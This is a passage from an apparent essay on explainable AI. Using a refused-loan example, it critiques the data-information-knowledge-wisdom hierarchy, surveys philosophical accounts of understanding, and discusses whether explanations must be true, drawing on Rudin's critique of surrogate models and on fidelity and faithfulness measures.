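People also don't need to go through the levels in order. The applicant could follow an instruction to have her record corrected and get the loan without ever learning why her score had changed. She could also see exactly why the bank refused her but not know how to complain, and so have understanding without the know-how that Ackoff says it includes.

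One popular summary, *Data, Information, Knowledge, and Wisdom*, removes understanding as a separate level and treats it as what supports each step from one level to the next. This is somewhat plausible, since the applicant needs to understand a little about the log before she can learn anything from the entry "2". But if people already need understanding to move from one level to the next, the hierarchy can't explain how they come to understand.

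### Can anyone start from data?

Frické first criticised the hierarchy in 2009, in an article also called *The knowledge pyramid*, arguing that it rests on two outdated philosophical positions. Operationalism equates a concept with the operations used to measure it, so that "temperature" means only what thermometers measure. Inductivism holds that general knowledge comes from generalising from particular observations. Someone who accepts both may believe they can start with instrument readings, before they have any theory, and work up the hierarchy.

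One objection is that even the readings depend on theory. Frické argues that when a voltmeter's needle points to 2, we need a theory of the instrument to conclude that the voltage in the circuit is 2 volts. The entries in the bank's log also look like bare observations, but they depend on a rule that someone chose. Suppose the applicant's March payment arrived eight days late because of the trouble with transfers. A bank that treats anything more than five days late as missed would record two missed payments and refuse the loan. A bank that allows 30 days would record one, and she would get the loan with a score of 6.

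Ilkka Tuomi had used the same point in 1999 to reverse the hierarchy. He argued that there are no raw data and that people need knowledge before they can have data. The bank must have believed that missed payments matter before it made a column for them. Similarly, the applicant had no reason to think about the week of the transfer trouble until she learned that the bank had counted March.

A defender of the hierarchy can accept much of this. Someone's theory shaped the log, but a loan officer can learn from its entries without knowing that theory. Records can also surprise the people who designed them, as when customers with long careers turn out to repay less often than the bank believed. Such surprises could not happen if the hierarchy were strictly upside down. In concluding, Frické allows that knowledge influences what people treat as data and that data also help to build knowledge.

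His logical objection is harder to answer. Ordinary databases store particular facts, which we can express with little more than "there is" and "and". Much information is universal, such as "all rattlesnakes are dangerous", and no list of dangerous rattlesnakes entails it. The problem affects explanations of AI outputs directly. Suppose a developer has only these four entries from the loan model's log:

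| Income | Missed payments | Years in job | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| $80,000 | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| $20,000 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| $100,000 | 5 | 1 | 6 |

The bank's formula produces all four scores. So does another formula, which ignores years in the job:

score = 2 × income − 3 × missed payments + 1

The two formulas give the same scores for everyone in the log because each person has been in their job for one year. But three more years in the job would raise our applicant's score to 6 under the bank's formula and leave it at 3 under the other. The developer can't tell from the log whether "stay in your job for three more years" is good advice.

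Ackoff could reply that he never required deduction. He wrote that information systems often process data statistically, and evidence can make a general statement more probable without proving it. Frické accepts that evidence can work this way, and considers Bayesianism, which describes how evidence changes probabilities, perhaps the best current theory of how it does. If the log also had an entry for someone who had been in the job for four years, that entry would decide between the two formulas.

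However, it could do so only because someone had already thought of both. It would also leave other possibilities open, such as a formula that stops counting years after the tenth. So the reply shows that data can support general statements, but not that data generate them. The developer of the loan model can avoid this problem by reading the formula, but researchers studying a large network have to propose a general account of what the network does and then test it against the network's outputs.

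Frické also points to statements about things nobody can observe. The mass of an electron, about 9.1 × 10⁻³¹ kilograms, is information, but it isn't data in Ackoff's sense because it isn't an observable property. A bank's statement that "we consider you a high credit risk" is similar. The log contains missed payments but not risk, which gets its meaning from a theory about who repays. Ackoff could reply that physicists infer the mass from instrument readings and the bank infers the risk from its records, but both inferences need a theory that the readings and records don't contain.

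### Skill and judgement

The step from information to knowledge has a different problem. Ackoff treats knowledge as know-how, and Frické argues that much know-how isn't refined information. Knowing that a lower body position reduces drag can help a cyclist, but no collection of such facts is enough to enable someone to ride, and people who can ride can't put most of what they know into words. An experienced loan officer may likewise sense that a file needs a second look without being able to state a rule for choosing such files.

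Some know-how consists of rules, such as the rules for solving a quadratic equation. Ackoff seems to have meant this kind, since he placed knowledge in instructions. The applicant's know-how is also mostly of this kind, because a bank can list the steps for correcting a record. Frické suggests that managers would do better to treat knowledge as knowing that something is true, and to count rules among the truths. A database can store a rule such as "if the thermostat is set lower, the room will become cooler".

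This leaves the hierarchy with a dilemma. If knowledge is skill, information often can't produce it. If knowledge is a set of true statements, it hardly differs from information, which Frické takes to be true statements in recorded form, so there is no step from information to knowledge to explain. "Your score was 3" and "a missed payment lowers the score by 3" would then be on the same level, although the applicant can do more with the second statement.

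Wisdom fits even less well at the top of the pyramid. It needs data, information and know-how, but Frické puts it in an entirely different category because it also concerns which goals are worth pursuing. Memorising an encyclopaedia's worth of facts about countries doesn't make someone wise. Suppose two people are refused a loan for the same reason and understand the refusal equally well. One contests it because she needs a car to get to work, while the other lets it go because his sister has offered to lend him the money. More facts about the model wouldn't settle which of them chose well.

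Ackoff partly agreed with this, because he held that wisdom needs a human being who makes value judgements. He included it in the hierarchy because people who can control a system still have to decide what to use it for. Frické reports that Anett Hoppe and colleagues proposed in 2011 to drop wisdom and keep the other three levels. Dropping it makes little difference for explanations. A bank's letter can include what the applicant needs for her decision, such as the deadline for complaints, but the quality of her decision is a poor measure of the letter.

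### Inconsistent definitions and a misleading shape

People who use the hierarchy define its terms differently, although the objections so far assume they agree. In 2007, Rowley compared the definitions in widely read textbooks and found that authors typically define each level above data by the level below it, but agree less about the processes that lead from one level to the next. A theory of explanation would need an account of those processes. Chaim Zins, also in 2007, collected 130 definitions of data, information and knowledge from 45 leading researchers, nearly one per person for each term.

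Some of this variety is harmless. The score of 3 can be data in the log and information in the applicant's letter, because Ackoff's distinction depends on how people use the score. Other differences change the meaning of the levels. Baudin, in *A Lifetime Of Systems Thinking*, defines information as a perceived reduction in uncertainty and knowledge as information that is objectively true. By that definition, the statement "you missed a payment in July" is knowledge if it is true, but for Ackoff it is information because it gives no instruction. If a bank promised to give its customers knowledge, whether a letter with that statement kept the promise would depend on the definition used.

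Baudin also disputes the claim, which Ackoff still made in 1999, that value increases towards the top of the hierarchy. Google, Amazon and Facebook make their money from data and are far larger than firms that sell analysis. But a company's earnings from data show little about how useful data are to someone who wants an explanation, such as the applicant, who would gain almost nothing from a copy of the bank's entire log.

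David Weinberger objected to the pyramid itself in 2010. In passages that Frické quotes, he argues that its shape makes knowledge look like what is left after people filter out more and more of what they have. In his view, people reach knowledge through curiosity, mistakes, conversation and chance, and decide along the way which information is relevant. The applicant's story supports him, because she found the bank's error by adding her memory of a week in March, which was not in the bank's data.

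This criticism applies more to the pyramid than to Ackoff. Williams, in *Models, Metaphors and Symbols for Information and Knowledge Systems* (2014), considers the pyramid to be other people's simple picture of the original proposals. According to Managing Research Library's *understanding*, an entry in an online lexicon, Ackoff held that people need understanding to determine which data are relevant, which is close to Tuomi's reversal, and that they understand more by expanding the system they look at, not by reducing it. To understand why the loan model counts years in the job, for example, someone might have to look beyond the model to how the bank's past customers lost their incomes. But Ackoff's own percentages shrink towards the top, so he is partly responsible for the picture.

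Murray Jennex and Summer Bartczak suggested in 2013 that the order of quantities is reversed, with more information than data and more knowledge than information. The loan case shows how this could be true. From three entries in the log, a person can work out the applicant's score, how far it is from the score needed for a loan, and the effect of every possible change in income, missed payments or years in the job. This is far more information than the three entries, although the person also needs to know the formula.

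### The pyramid as a management tool

Frické's remaining objection is that the hierarchy encourages people to collect as much data as possible and wait for it to become information. He recalls Karl Popper's story of a man who spent his life writing down everything he observed and left the notes to the Royal Society, where they were useless to science. A bank could do the same by storing every number its model calculates in the hope that an explanation will emerge later. Frické recommends starting with a question and using it to decide what data to look for. Liao and Varshney approach explanations in the same way, starting with what users ask.

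Jennex defended the pyramid in 2009 by narrowing its purpose. He described it as a product of knowledge management, not a feature of reality. Organisations look for the knowledge or wisdom they need for specific tasks rather than trying to capture all of it. For example, a bank that wants fewer complaints would start with that task and gather only the data relevant to it.

This answers the charge of blind collection well, because the task now determines which data matter. But it means giving up the claim that knowledge arises from data, since the managers' goals and what they already know about complaints come first. The pyramid's value also now depends on whether it helps managers. Williams agrees that organisations benefit from a simple shared model of how data, information and knowledge relate, but doubts that it should be a hierarchy. People who assume that enough processing will produce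 knowledge may design systems badly.

Bernstein makes a more limited case for keeping the hierarchy. He concedes that it is wrong to assume knowledge develops through its stages, and calls for reappraising the hierarchy, but not necessarily for banishing it as Frické wants. He values it as a framework for teaching and reflection, partly because people can use it in reverse to ask what lower-level material a piece of wisdom came from. A loan officer could work backwards from the decision to reject a complaint, through the reasons for that decision, to the entries in the log.

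Bernstein also tried to build an opposite hierarchy, from missing data through misinformation and ignorance to folly, and found that it doesn't work. Misinterpretation or unsound reasoning can lead from accurate information to errors, which can enter at any point between data and wisdom. An applicant who correctly reads that her income contributed −2 may wrongly conclude that an average income would have got her the loan. Checking every fact in the letter wouldn't reveal this mistake, because she makes it when she draws a conclusion from those facts.

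### Five functions instead of five levels

Eduardo's revision of the hierarchy restores understanding and drops the climb. He argues that without understanding the hierarchy has no place for the critical evaluation of models. He turns Ackoff's five levels into functions that can influence one another in any order, and gives each its own question:

| Function | Eduardo's question | Loan case |
|---|---|---|
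| Data | What did people observe? | The entries in the log |
| Information | What do the observations mean? | Which late payments count as missed |
| Knowledge | What does the model represent or predict? | A score of 3 |
| Understanding | How reliable are the model's outputs and interpretations? | Whether people who have just changed jobs really repay less often |
| Wisdom | What action is justified? | Whether to refuse, lend less or ask for a guarantor |

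One of Eduardo's examples is an AI system that helps a health insurer review claims. It reads an invoice for $1,200, although the insurer normally allows $400 for the procedure. The difference might suggest fraud, but the system may have misread the amount, chosen the wrong billing code or overlooked that the invoice covers several units. Three units would account for the whole difference. Because the reading may be unreliable, the system checks the document again, and a corrected reading can remove the suspicion. In his terms, understanding has changed the information, which couldn't happen if people only moved up the hierarchy.

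A second example shows why Eduardo separates prediction from evaluation. An insurer may predict next year's medical costs well and still be wrong to use them as a measure of who needs care. He cites a 2019 study of an algorithm for managing patients' health, in which Obermeyer and others found that using cost as a substitute for need introduced substantial racial bias. A feature attribution for such a model could be completely accurate about the predicted cost and still not reveal this problem.

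He also separates evaluation from action. Two financial institutions may estimate the same possible losses, check the estimate equally well and still reasonably act differently, because they have different amounts of capital or tolerate different risks. Ackoff had made wisdom depend on a human being. Eduardo likewise doesn't attribute moral judgement to the software, and uses "wisdom" to mean the quality of an organisation's policies and oversight.

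The revision avoids several of the objections to the pyramid. It allows theory to shape data, as Tuomi demanded, and doesn't treat judgement as condensed facts. But Eduardo supports it with worked illustrations and doesn't test whether people who use the five functions find more errors than others. The revision also changes the meaning of "understanding" from Ackoff's, which was knowing why something happened, to mainly knowing whether a model deserves to be relied on. An applicant who can follow every step from her details to the score of 3 knows why she was refused, but she may not know whether the model predicts repayment well.

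### Separating the questions

The levels can still help to show which questions an explanation leaves open, even though they don't form a climb. Suppose the bank writes only, "You scored 3, and we require 6." The applicant learns what happened but not how to change it or why the score was so low. If the bank adds, "With one fewer missed payment, you would have got the loan", she also learns one way the result could have been different. To understand why, she needs to know how the missed payments counted alongside her income and her time in the job. She still has to decide for herself whether to complain.

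The hierarchy's levels are better for classifying questions than sentences, because a sentence's level depends on the question it answers. If an applicant asks which input had the largest effect, "Your missed payments lowered your score the most" is information. If she asks why the bank refused her, the same sentence is at least part of an explanation.

The levels also don't show how to get from an answer to one question to an answer to another. The bank could follow "You scored 3" with the scores of a thousand other applicants, and she might still not know why hers was low. It could instead give her the much shorter formula, and she could work out the reason if she knew how to read a weighted sum. Which addition helps depends on how it relates to her question and what she can do with it, not on the amount of data or its place in the pyramid.

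## What can people do once they understand an output?

Suppose the bank writes only, "We refused your application because of your missed payments." The applicant believes this, and it is true. But she may be unable to tell whether one missed payment would also have led to a refusal, or whether a higher income could have made up for two. Many philosophers would say she knows the reason for the refusal but doesn't yet understand it.

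The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Understanding* (2021) describes two differences between knowledge and understanding. Understanding usually takes more work, and it involves connections between facts, while a piece of knowledge can stand alone. Someone can glance out of the window and know that it is raining without any idea why. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard gives the example of someone who learns from a reliable source that the moon's gravity causes the tides. She knows the cause, but she will probably keep asking questions until she sees how the moon's pull makes the water rise and fall.

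The applicant wants what philosophers call *understanding-why*, which concerns a particular event such as the refusal. *Objectual understanding* concerns a whole subject, such as the loan model or consumer lending. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* also lists understanding that something is the case, but "I understand that you have refused my application" often means little more than "I know". Understanding-why and objectual understanding overlap, because the applicant needs some idea of how the model weighs missed payments against income to understand her refusal. She doesn't need to know how it treats people who have spent 25 years in a job, though the developer does.

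### What is grasping?

Philosophers often say that a person who understands something "grasps" how its parts are connected. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they rarely explain whether "grasps" is a metaphor or, if it is, what it stands for.

According to Stephen Grimm, grasping a system means being able to work out how a change in one part would affect the others. He compares this to having a map of what depends on what, with values that can vary. For the loan model, the map would have arrows from the three inputs to the score and from the score to the decision. The version that doubles the penalty for missed payments for anyone with less than two years in the job would need another arrow, because time in the job also changes how many points a missed payment takes off. Someone who grasped this would see that one more year in the job would raise the applicant's score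 by 7 points, from −3 to 4 (8 − 6 + 2).

Alison Hills breaks grasping down into six abilities, which she regards as necessary for understanding why something is so. The applicant might show them as follows:

| Ability | Loan case |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | She follows the loan officer's account of her score |
| Explain it in her own words | She tells her sister that two missed payments cancelled most of what her income had earned her |
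| Infer the outcome from the reason | From a score of 3 and a requirement of 6, she concludes that the bank would refuse |
| Do the same in a similar case | She concludes that the bank would also refuse someone like her with three missed payments |
| Give the reason when told the outcome | Asked why the bank refused her, she names the missed payments |
| Do the same in a similar case | Told that the bank refused a colleague on $20,000 who had never missed a payment, she suggests that his income was too low |

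Hills allows that people have these abilities to different degrees, and that some cases may require other abilities as well. She doesn't think more facts could replace the abilities, because a person could have all the extra facts and still lack the judgement to draw new conclusions from them.

Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding: not know-how* (2018) that abilities don't set understanding apart, because the ones it involves are of the same kind as those in ordinary knowledge. Even to know that a traffic light is red, I have to be able to notice if it changes. Kareem Khalifa also finds nothing special about these abilities, and emphasises the ability to evaluate explanations reliably. If one clerk blamed the applicant's missed payments and another blamed her other debts, the applicant would need to be able to tell which clerk was right.

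These objections may show that understanding is closer to knowledge than Hills thinks, but they don't show that someone can understand a refusal without being able to use the explanation. The second point matters more for judging explanations.

If understanding consists of abilities, a letter may not be able to convey it the way a timetable conveys train times. Hills thinks it is difficult or impossible to pass on abilities just by telling people things. Grimm objects that if I ask why you are late and you answer "traffic", I understand at once. But that is because I already know how traffic delays people. Similarly, an applicant who knows how credit scoring works could learn a lot from "because of your missed payments", while one who doesn't would need the rest of the calculation.

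### Seeing the consequences without calculating

Henk de Regt's account concerns scientists, who have to use a theory to build explanations. He calls a theory intelligible if it has qualities that help scientists use it. Which qualities help depends on their skills and background, so no theory is intelligible to everybody. According to a review of his 2017 book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, de Regt considers a theory intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences in a general way "without performing exact calculations". For example, someone who pictures a gas as a crowd of moving particles can see that heating it in a sealed container will raise the pressure.

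A loan officer would meet de Regt's criterion if she could see at a glance that one more missed payment would outweigh a $10,000 raise. An applicant with a calculator might work out every score correctly without having this sense of the model. The applicant could still understand the model in some other way, because the criterion is only a sufficient condition for intelligibility.

De Regt holds that understanding a phenomenon requires an explanation that is based on an intelligible theory, fits the observations and is consistent. The review objects that a made-up story could meet these conditions. A bank officer could explain every refusal by saying that the model punishes carelessness, and interpret each file to fit that story. To expose the story, we would have to ask the officer to predict decisions the bank hasn't made yet.

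*A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (2025) extends de Regt's approach from theories to technical artefacts, and proposes testing understanding by asking people what would happen if things were different. It builds on Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski, who hold that people understand more if they can answer a wider range of such questions more precisely. By this measure, an applicant understands a little if she knows only that one fewer missed payment would have changed the outcome. She understands more if she can also say how much income would make up for each missed payment ($15,000).

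### Six abilities and the refused loan

Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) apply these ideas to AI systems in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*. They found that several fields, including philosophy, psychology and human factors research (the study of how people work with technical systems), describe understanding partly in terms of abilities. They sorted the abilities that matter for XAI into six clusters. Their example is a system that ranks job applicants, but the clusters apply equally well to the loan example.

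| Ability | Who needs it | What the person can do | What could support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising | A loan officer in the first week | See that "3" is a score and too low for a loan | A clear label, such as "Score 3, loans from 6" |
| Assessing | The applicant | Notice that the refusal depends on a payment she did make | A feature attribution with the entries behind it |
| Predicting | A debt adviser | Tell clients whether the bank would approve them | Attributions for several cases, or a surrogate rule |
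| Intervening | The applicant or the developer | Change an input to get the loan, or change the model | A counterfactual for the applicant, the formula for the developer |
| Explaining | A loan officer on the phone | Describe how the score came about | An attribution with its baseline, or the formula |
| Designing | The developer | Specify a model that does what the bank wants | The formula and the reasons for each part of it |

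Recognising is enough for an officer who only has to carry out the model's decisions. Even recognising is harder than it seems when the explanation is an unlabelled heat map or a table of correlations.

People can sometimes assess an output without an explanation. If the bank's letter gave the applicant's income as −$40,000, she would see the mistake immediately. In other cases, a list of influential inputs isn't enough. She may learn that her short time in the job lowered her score and still not know whether it is reasonable for the bank to count that. Speith and colleagues, following the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, would then have the organisation add its reasons for using that criterion.

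The debt adviser predicts the decision from a client's details, and could learn to do this just by watching enough cases. Intervening works in the other direction, because the applicant starts with the 6 points she wants and works back to what would have to change. Doing so usually requires knowing which inputs matter.

A counterfactual gives her only the result of that backward reasoning. Suppose she learns that four years in the job would be enough, but her income then falls to $30,000 while she waits. After four years her score would be 6 − 6 + 4 = 4, and the bank would refuse her again. She would need at least the weights to revise her plan.

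The developer can change the model itself. Suppose the bank doesn't want to approve the person who earns $100,000 and has missed five payments while refusing the person who earns $20,000 and has missed none. The developer could raise the penalty to 4 points per missed payment and approve scores of 5 or more. If both people have been in their jobs for a year, the one earning $20,000 would then score 5 and get the loan, and the one earning $100,000 would score 1 and be refused. An explanation that covered only our applicant's refusal would not have suggested this change.

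Unlike intervening, explaining requires words. A developer may be able to adjust the weights but be bad at describing them, and a loan officer may describe them well without having access to the code. Explanations can also be partial. The officer can name the missed payments as the main reason without mentioning the weights, whereas a complete explanation would cover every part of the model and how the parts interact.

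Speith and colleagues regard such a complete explanation as practically a design for the system. They don't count training a large network as designing it, because the engineers can't specify what its components do. By that standard, the people who build the most capable AI systems lack the sixth ability for their own products.

### Why the order is only a tendency

The six clusters form a pyramid, with recognising at the bottom and designing at the top. Intervening and explaining share a level. The higher abilities tend to be more demanding, though there are many exceptions. Each level doesn't necessarily arise from the one below, as levels are supposed to in the data-information-knowledge-wisdom pyramid.

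How hard it is to assess or predict something depends on what it is. It is fairly easy to check whether one refusal depended on a particular input, and much harder to check whether a model treats different groups fairly overall. The revised version of Bloom's taxonomy, a widely used classification of what students learn to do, places evaluating fifth out of six. Speith and colleagues put assessing second because they mean an initial judgement that something is wrong, as when an applicant spots a wrong date. An auditor who has to decide whether the bank should count years in the job at all is evaluating in Bloom's sense, and may need most of the abilities that Speith and colleagues place above assessing.

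A person can also have a higher ability without the lower ones. The applicant has never seen the formula, but she can assess whether the refusal was appropriate because she remembers paying. The developer can explain the score of 3 completely by deriving it from the formula, but can't assess the refusal without knowing about the bank's trouble with transfers in March. A bank that tested only whether its staff could explain scores would therefore learn little about whether they could identify bad ones.

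Speith and colleagues therefore advise that an explanation should support whatever ability the person's need requires, rather than always aim for the top of the pyramid. This explains how understanding leads to satisfied needs, which Langer and colleagues had left open. For example, an applicant who wants to contest a refusal has to be able to assess it, and one who wants to succeed next time has to be able to intervene.

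### Knowing that and knowing how

*Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two types of understanding, each ranging from shallow to deep. *Comprehension* is knowing that something is so and being able to put it into words. *Enabledness* is knowing how to do or decide something.

A short program that prints the song "99 Bottles" illustrates the model. The program repeats the verse, subtracting one bottle each time. A learner with shallow comprehension knows that the verse repeats as long as any bottles remain. With shallow enabledness, she can make the song start at 77. Deep comprehension might let her notice that the program will eventually print "1 bottles", and deep enabledness would let her rearrange the program to fix it.

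The refused loan fits the same four fields:

| | Shallow | Deep |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | The applicant knows that her missed payments lowered her score the most | She knows how the inputs offset one another, so that someone on $80,000 with the same missed payments gets a loan |
| Enabledness | She can follow the bank's steps for correcting a record | She can work out that on $50,000 she would need only two years in the job |

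Buschmeier and colleagues consider the differences between understanding and knowledge marginal at best. Their model uses depth to explain much of what other philosophers explain by grasping, because deep comprehension consists of closely connected concepts.

The two models overlap considerably. Intervening and designing are forms of enabledness, and a person who can explain something shows comprehension. The main advantage of the four fields is that they separate the depth of understanding from its type. This makes it easy to describe an applicant who understands credit scoring deeply but doesn't know how to file a complaint, whereas with a pyramid we tend to ask which of two people is higher up. But the six abilities are more useful for deciding what to ask people to do in a study, because each corresponds to a kind of task, whereas "deep enabledness" doesn't specify one. According to Buschmeier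 and colleagues, neither comprehension nor enabledness develops in isolation, because complex actions usually require some comprehension.

### Can someone understand without showing it?

The applicant might see exactly why the bank refused her but not write the bank's language well enough to explain it. She would still seem to understand the refusal. Maya Krishnan has argued that abilities are more plausibly a result of interpretability than what it consists of, and Speith and colleagues consider a similar objection to their own account of understanding.

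Wilkenfeld (2013), in *Understanding as representation manipulability*, argues that to understand something is to have a mental representation of it that one can modify in useful ways, for instance to correct a small mistake or judge a similar case. This account handles the applicant's case, because she can do all of this in her head, so she understands even if she writes nothing. Wilkenfeld still ties understanding to practice, because a representation's practical effects determine whether it counts as understanding. He also lets the standard vary with the situation, so a student may understand a period of history in an introductory class but not among experts. It seems simpler to say, as Adam Carter does, that the student understands it to a lower degree than the experts do.

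Speith and colleagues reply that they want a conception of understanding that is useful in XAI, where people often need to act on a system or deal with others, rather than a definition of what understanding is. This is a good answer for the applicant's needs, since she can't contest the refusal if she can't state her case. It works less well for judging the letter. If the bank concluded from her silence that the letter had failed, it might rewrite a good letter when it should have let her complain in her own language. Anyone who uses abilities as evidence of understanding should therefore let people show those abilities in more than one way.

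Christoph Kelp raises a more abstract objection. He imagines a being that knows everything, and so presumably understands everything, but never draws an inference or makes a prediction. This example counts against accounts of understanding that require people to actively manipulate what they know. It counts less strongly against accounts that require only the ability to do so, because the being could have the ability without using it. A philosopher who ties understanding to abilities can also deny that knowing every fact is enough for understanding.

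### Can parroting or luck pass for understanding?

A loan officer could memorize the sentence "Your missed payments outweighed your income" and repeat it to every caller, and a debt adviser could guess a client's result correctly, without either of them understanding the decision. Speith and colleagues respond that such repetition and guessing don't count as explaining and predicting, and that good tests can tell the difference. Researchers can ask people to reword an explanation or to predict decisions for a range of altered cases. Someone who tosses a coin has a 1 in 2 chance of predicting one decision correctly but only a 1 in 1,024 chance of predicting ten in a row. The cases must include both approvals and refusals, because otherwise someone who always answers "refused" could score as well as someone who understands the decisions.

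The first half of this reply risks being circular. If repeating doesn't count as explaining because the speaker doesn't understand, we need to know what understanding is before we can identify the ability to explain. The second half avoids this by defining that ability as success across new cases, which we can check without referring to understanding.

If the adviser had a booklet listing the model's decision for every combination of inputs, he could predict all of them without relying on luck or memorised phrases. He would, in a sense, have one of the six abilities, but he could not say why the bank refused anybody. Testing several abilities separately helps, because a researcher who also asked him to explain a refusal would find the gap. Success at one kind of task is therefore weak evidence of understanding in general. Speith and colleagues accept that, on more demanding philosophical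 accounts, tests of ability can only suggest that someone understands.

A person can also be lucky in where an explanation comes from. Pritchard imagines a man who asks a fire officer why his house burned down. The officer is real and answers correctly, but everyone else nearby is dressed as a fire officer and would have made something up. Pritchard thinks the man understands why his house burned down, but was too lucky to count as knowing it. If the man had asked an impostor who happened to invent the right answer, Pritchard would say he didn't understand. A test of abilities would give the same result in both cases, because the man could do the same things with either answer. The bank therefore has to check separately that its explanations come from a reliable process.

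A person may also perform well with an inaccurate picture of the system. An adviser who wrongly thinks the bank refuses everybody with two missed payments will still be right about many clients. Wilkenfeld's *Muddy understanding* (2017) treats accuracy and ability as separate measures of how good someone's understanding is, so the adviser could do well on ability and badly on accuracy. Whether he understands at all depends on whether understanding requires truth, which philosophers dispute.

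### Ability or skill?

Stuart, in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* (2025), thinks that an ability alone isn't enough for understanding. A person with sharp eyesight can see more than a person with weaker eyesight but doesn't understand more as a result. By contrast, a radiologist who can spot tumours in X-ray images has learned to do so, controls how she scans the image and deserves credit for it. Stuart calls this a skill. On this account, people have *pragmatic understanding* of a system if they have the skills to manipulate it reliably for their purposes and are responsible for having acquired those skills.

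An experienced loan officer fits this description. After hundreds of files, she may notice immediately that a missed payment falls in the week of the transfer trouble, and if the bank raised the required score to 7, she would soon adjust. Stuart doesn't think she must be able to explain her method, since people often master something before anyone has described how they do it. He also argues that other kinds of understanding often depend on pragmatic understanding, because grasping an explanation is itself a skill.

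The requirement that people deserve credit is less convincing for the applicant. If a clear letter lets her easily see why the bank refused her, it has served its purpose, and it would be strange to rate her understanding lower because it took no effort. Stuart accepts that easy cases exist, such as an adult learning a new traffic sign, but calls them a "deviant" kind of pragmatic understanding that matters less to philosophers of science. This may be the most common kind of understanding that people get from explanations of AI outputs.

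The distinction between abilities and skills helps us decide what to expect of an explanation. A letter explaining a loan decision can give an applicant the ability to find a wrong entry or follow a procedure the first time she reads it. Recognizing files that need a second look is a skill, which a new loan officer can't get from a letter. She needs practice on many cases, with explanations along the way and feedback on which of her judgements were wrong.

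## Must an explanation be true to give understanding?

The surrogate rule "refuse anyone with two or more missed payments" takes seconds to learn and correctly predicts our applicant's refusal, but it is false. If she earned $100,000, with the same two missed payments and one year in the job, she would score 15 and get the loan. It isn't obvious whether she would understand her refusal if the bank explained it with this rule.

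Traditional theories of scientific explanation hold that what gives understanding must be true, a requirement philosophers call *factivity*. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, by the philosopher Andrés Páez, reports the usual argument that without factivity, we would have to accept that phlogiston theory explained fire, even though phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly release, doesn't exist. Duncan Pritchard gives an everyday case. A man believes that vandals burned down his house, but the cause was faulty wiring. Even if his story is coherent, he doesn't understand why the house burned down. Similarly, an applicant who wrongly believes that the bank refused her because of her other debts doesn't understand why it refused her.

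There is also a moral reason to require explanations to be true. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, argues that organisations owe people a justification for decisions that affect them. If a bank tells an applicant that her income was too low when it rejected her for another reason, it hasn't justified its decision to her.

Moderate factivists require only the central statements of an explanation to be true. The rule contains a true statement, that missed payments count against applicants, and a false one, that two are always too many. If the applicant only wants to know what hurt her most, the true statement is central, and she may understand enough. If she wants to know whether a raise would help, the false one is central. It implies that no raise would help, but a raise to $55,000 would be enough.

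### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that surrogates can't meet the full requirement, because explanations of opaque models "must be wrong". She uses "explanation" to mean a second model that replicates most of what the first one does. If it replicated everything, the bank could discard the original and use the explanation instead. A surrogate that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and someone who doesn't know which group their case is in can't rely on it.

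Even a surrogate that agrees very closely with a model can give the wrong reason for the model's outputs. Rudin imagines a model that uses age and criminal history to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Both correlate with race in the data she has worked with, so a surrogate could predict the model's outputs fairly well from race. The explanation given to a defendant would then be that the model predicted an arrest because he is black, although the model has no input for race. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS, a risk assessment tool that American courts use. ProPublica fitted a simple model that depended on race and concluded that COMPAS depended on it too. Rudin would call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" and reserve "explanation" for accounts of what a model computes.

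For high-stakes decisions, she recommends models that people can read directly. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but three rules about age, sex and earlier offences predict new arrests about as accurately. Her recommendation is hard to dispute when a simple model performs as well as an opaque one.

The claim that explanations must be wrong applies only to explanations that stand in for the whole model. "With one fewer missed payment, you would have got the loan" is true, even though the bank couldn't use it to decide other applications. A rule can also be made true by narrowing it to fewer cases. For example, the bank refuses everyone who has at least two missed payments, has spent no more than one year in the job and earns less than $55,000. This rule has no exceptions, covers our applicant and is still easy to read. For a large network, though, it may be impractical to find such a rule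 and prove that it always holds.

### How fidelity is measured

Researchers usually measure a surrogate's fidelity by its agreement rate:

fidelity = cases in which the surrogate and the model give the same output ÷ cases compared

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) contrasts this with exact equivalence, where the surrogate g and the model h give the same output, g(x) = h(x), for every input x in the relevant range. Some methods enforce exact equivalence, but the difficulty depends strongly on the kinds of model involved.

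The agreement rate also depends on the cases. Here is the same rule about two missed payments, compared with the bank's model on three sets of applicants:

| Applicants compared | Same decision | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 100 typical applicants, half of them with two or more missed payments | 90 | 90% |
| 27 applicants similar to ours | 22 | 81% |
| All 4,200 combinations of inputs in the earlier list | 1,899 | 45% |

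The typical applicants are the 100 from the information-theory example, with "many missed payments" meaning two or more. The similar applicants earn $30,000, $40,000 or $50,000, have missed one to three payments and have spent up to two years in the job. The full list includes many people with high incomes and many missed payments, who rarely apply in practice. On that list, a rule that approved everybody would agree with the model 73% of the time, far more often than the surrogate does. A fidelity figure therefore means little unless we know which cases it covers.

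The agreement rate also compares only outputs, so it can't detect the error in Rudin's example about race.

### Convincing and faithful explanations

Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, who study language technology, argued in 2020 for separating faithfulness, or how accurately an explanation reflects the system's reasoning, from plausibility, or how convincing people find it. Blaming the refusal on other debts would be plausible but unfaithful. "We approved a customer with five missed payments because she earns $100,000" is faithful, since she scores 6, but many people would find it hard to believe.

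Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that researchers can't measure faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation looks right. In a well-known example, a model distinguished photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies very reliably, but LIME revealed that it relied on the snow in the background. Snow makes no sense as a reason for calling an animal a wolf, so the developers would have missed the flaw if they had preferred explanations that looked sensible.

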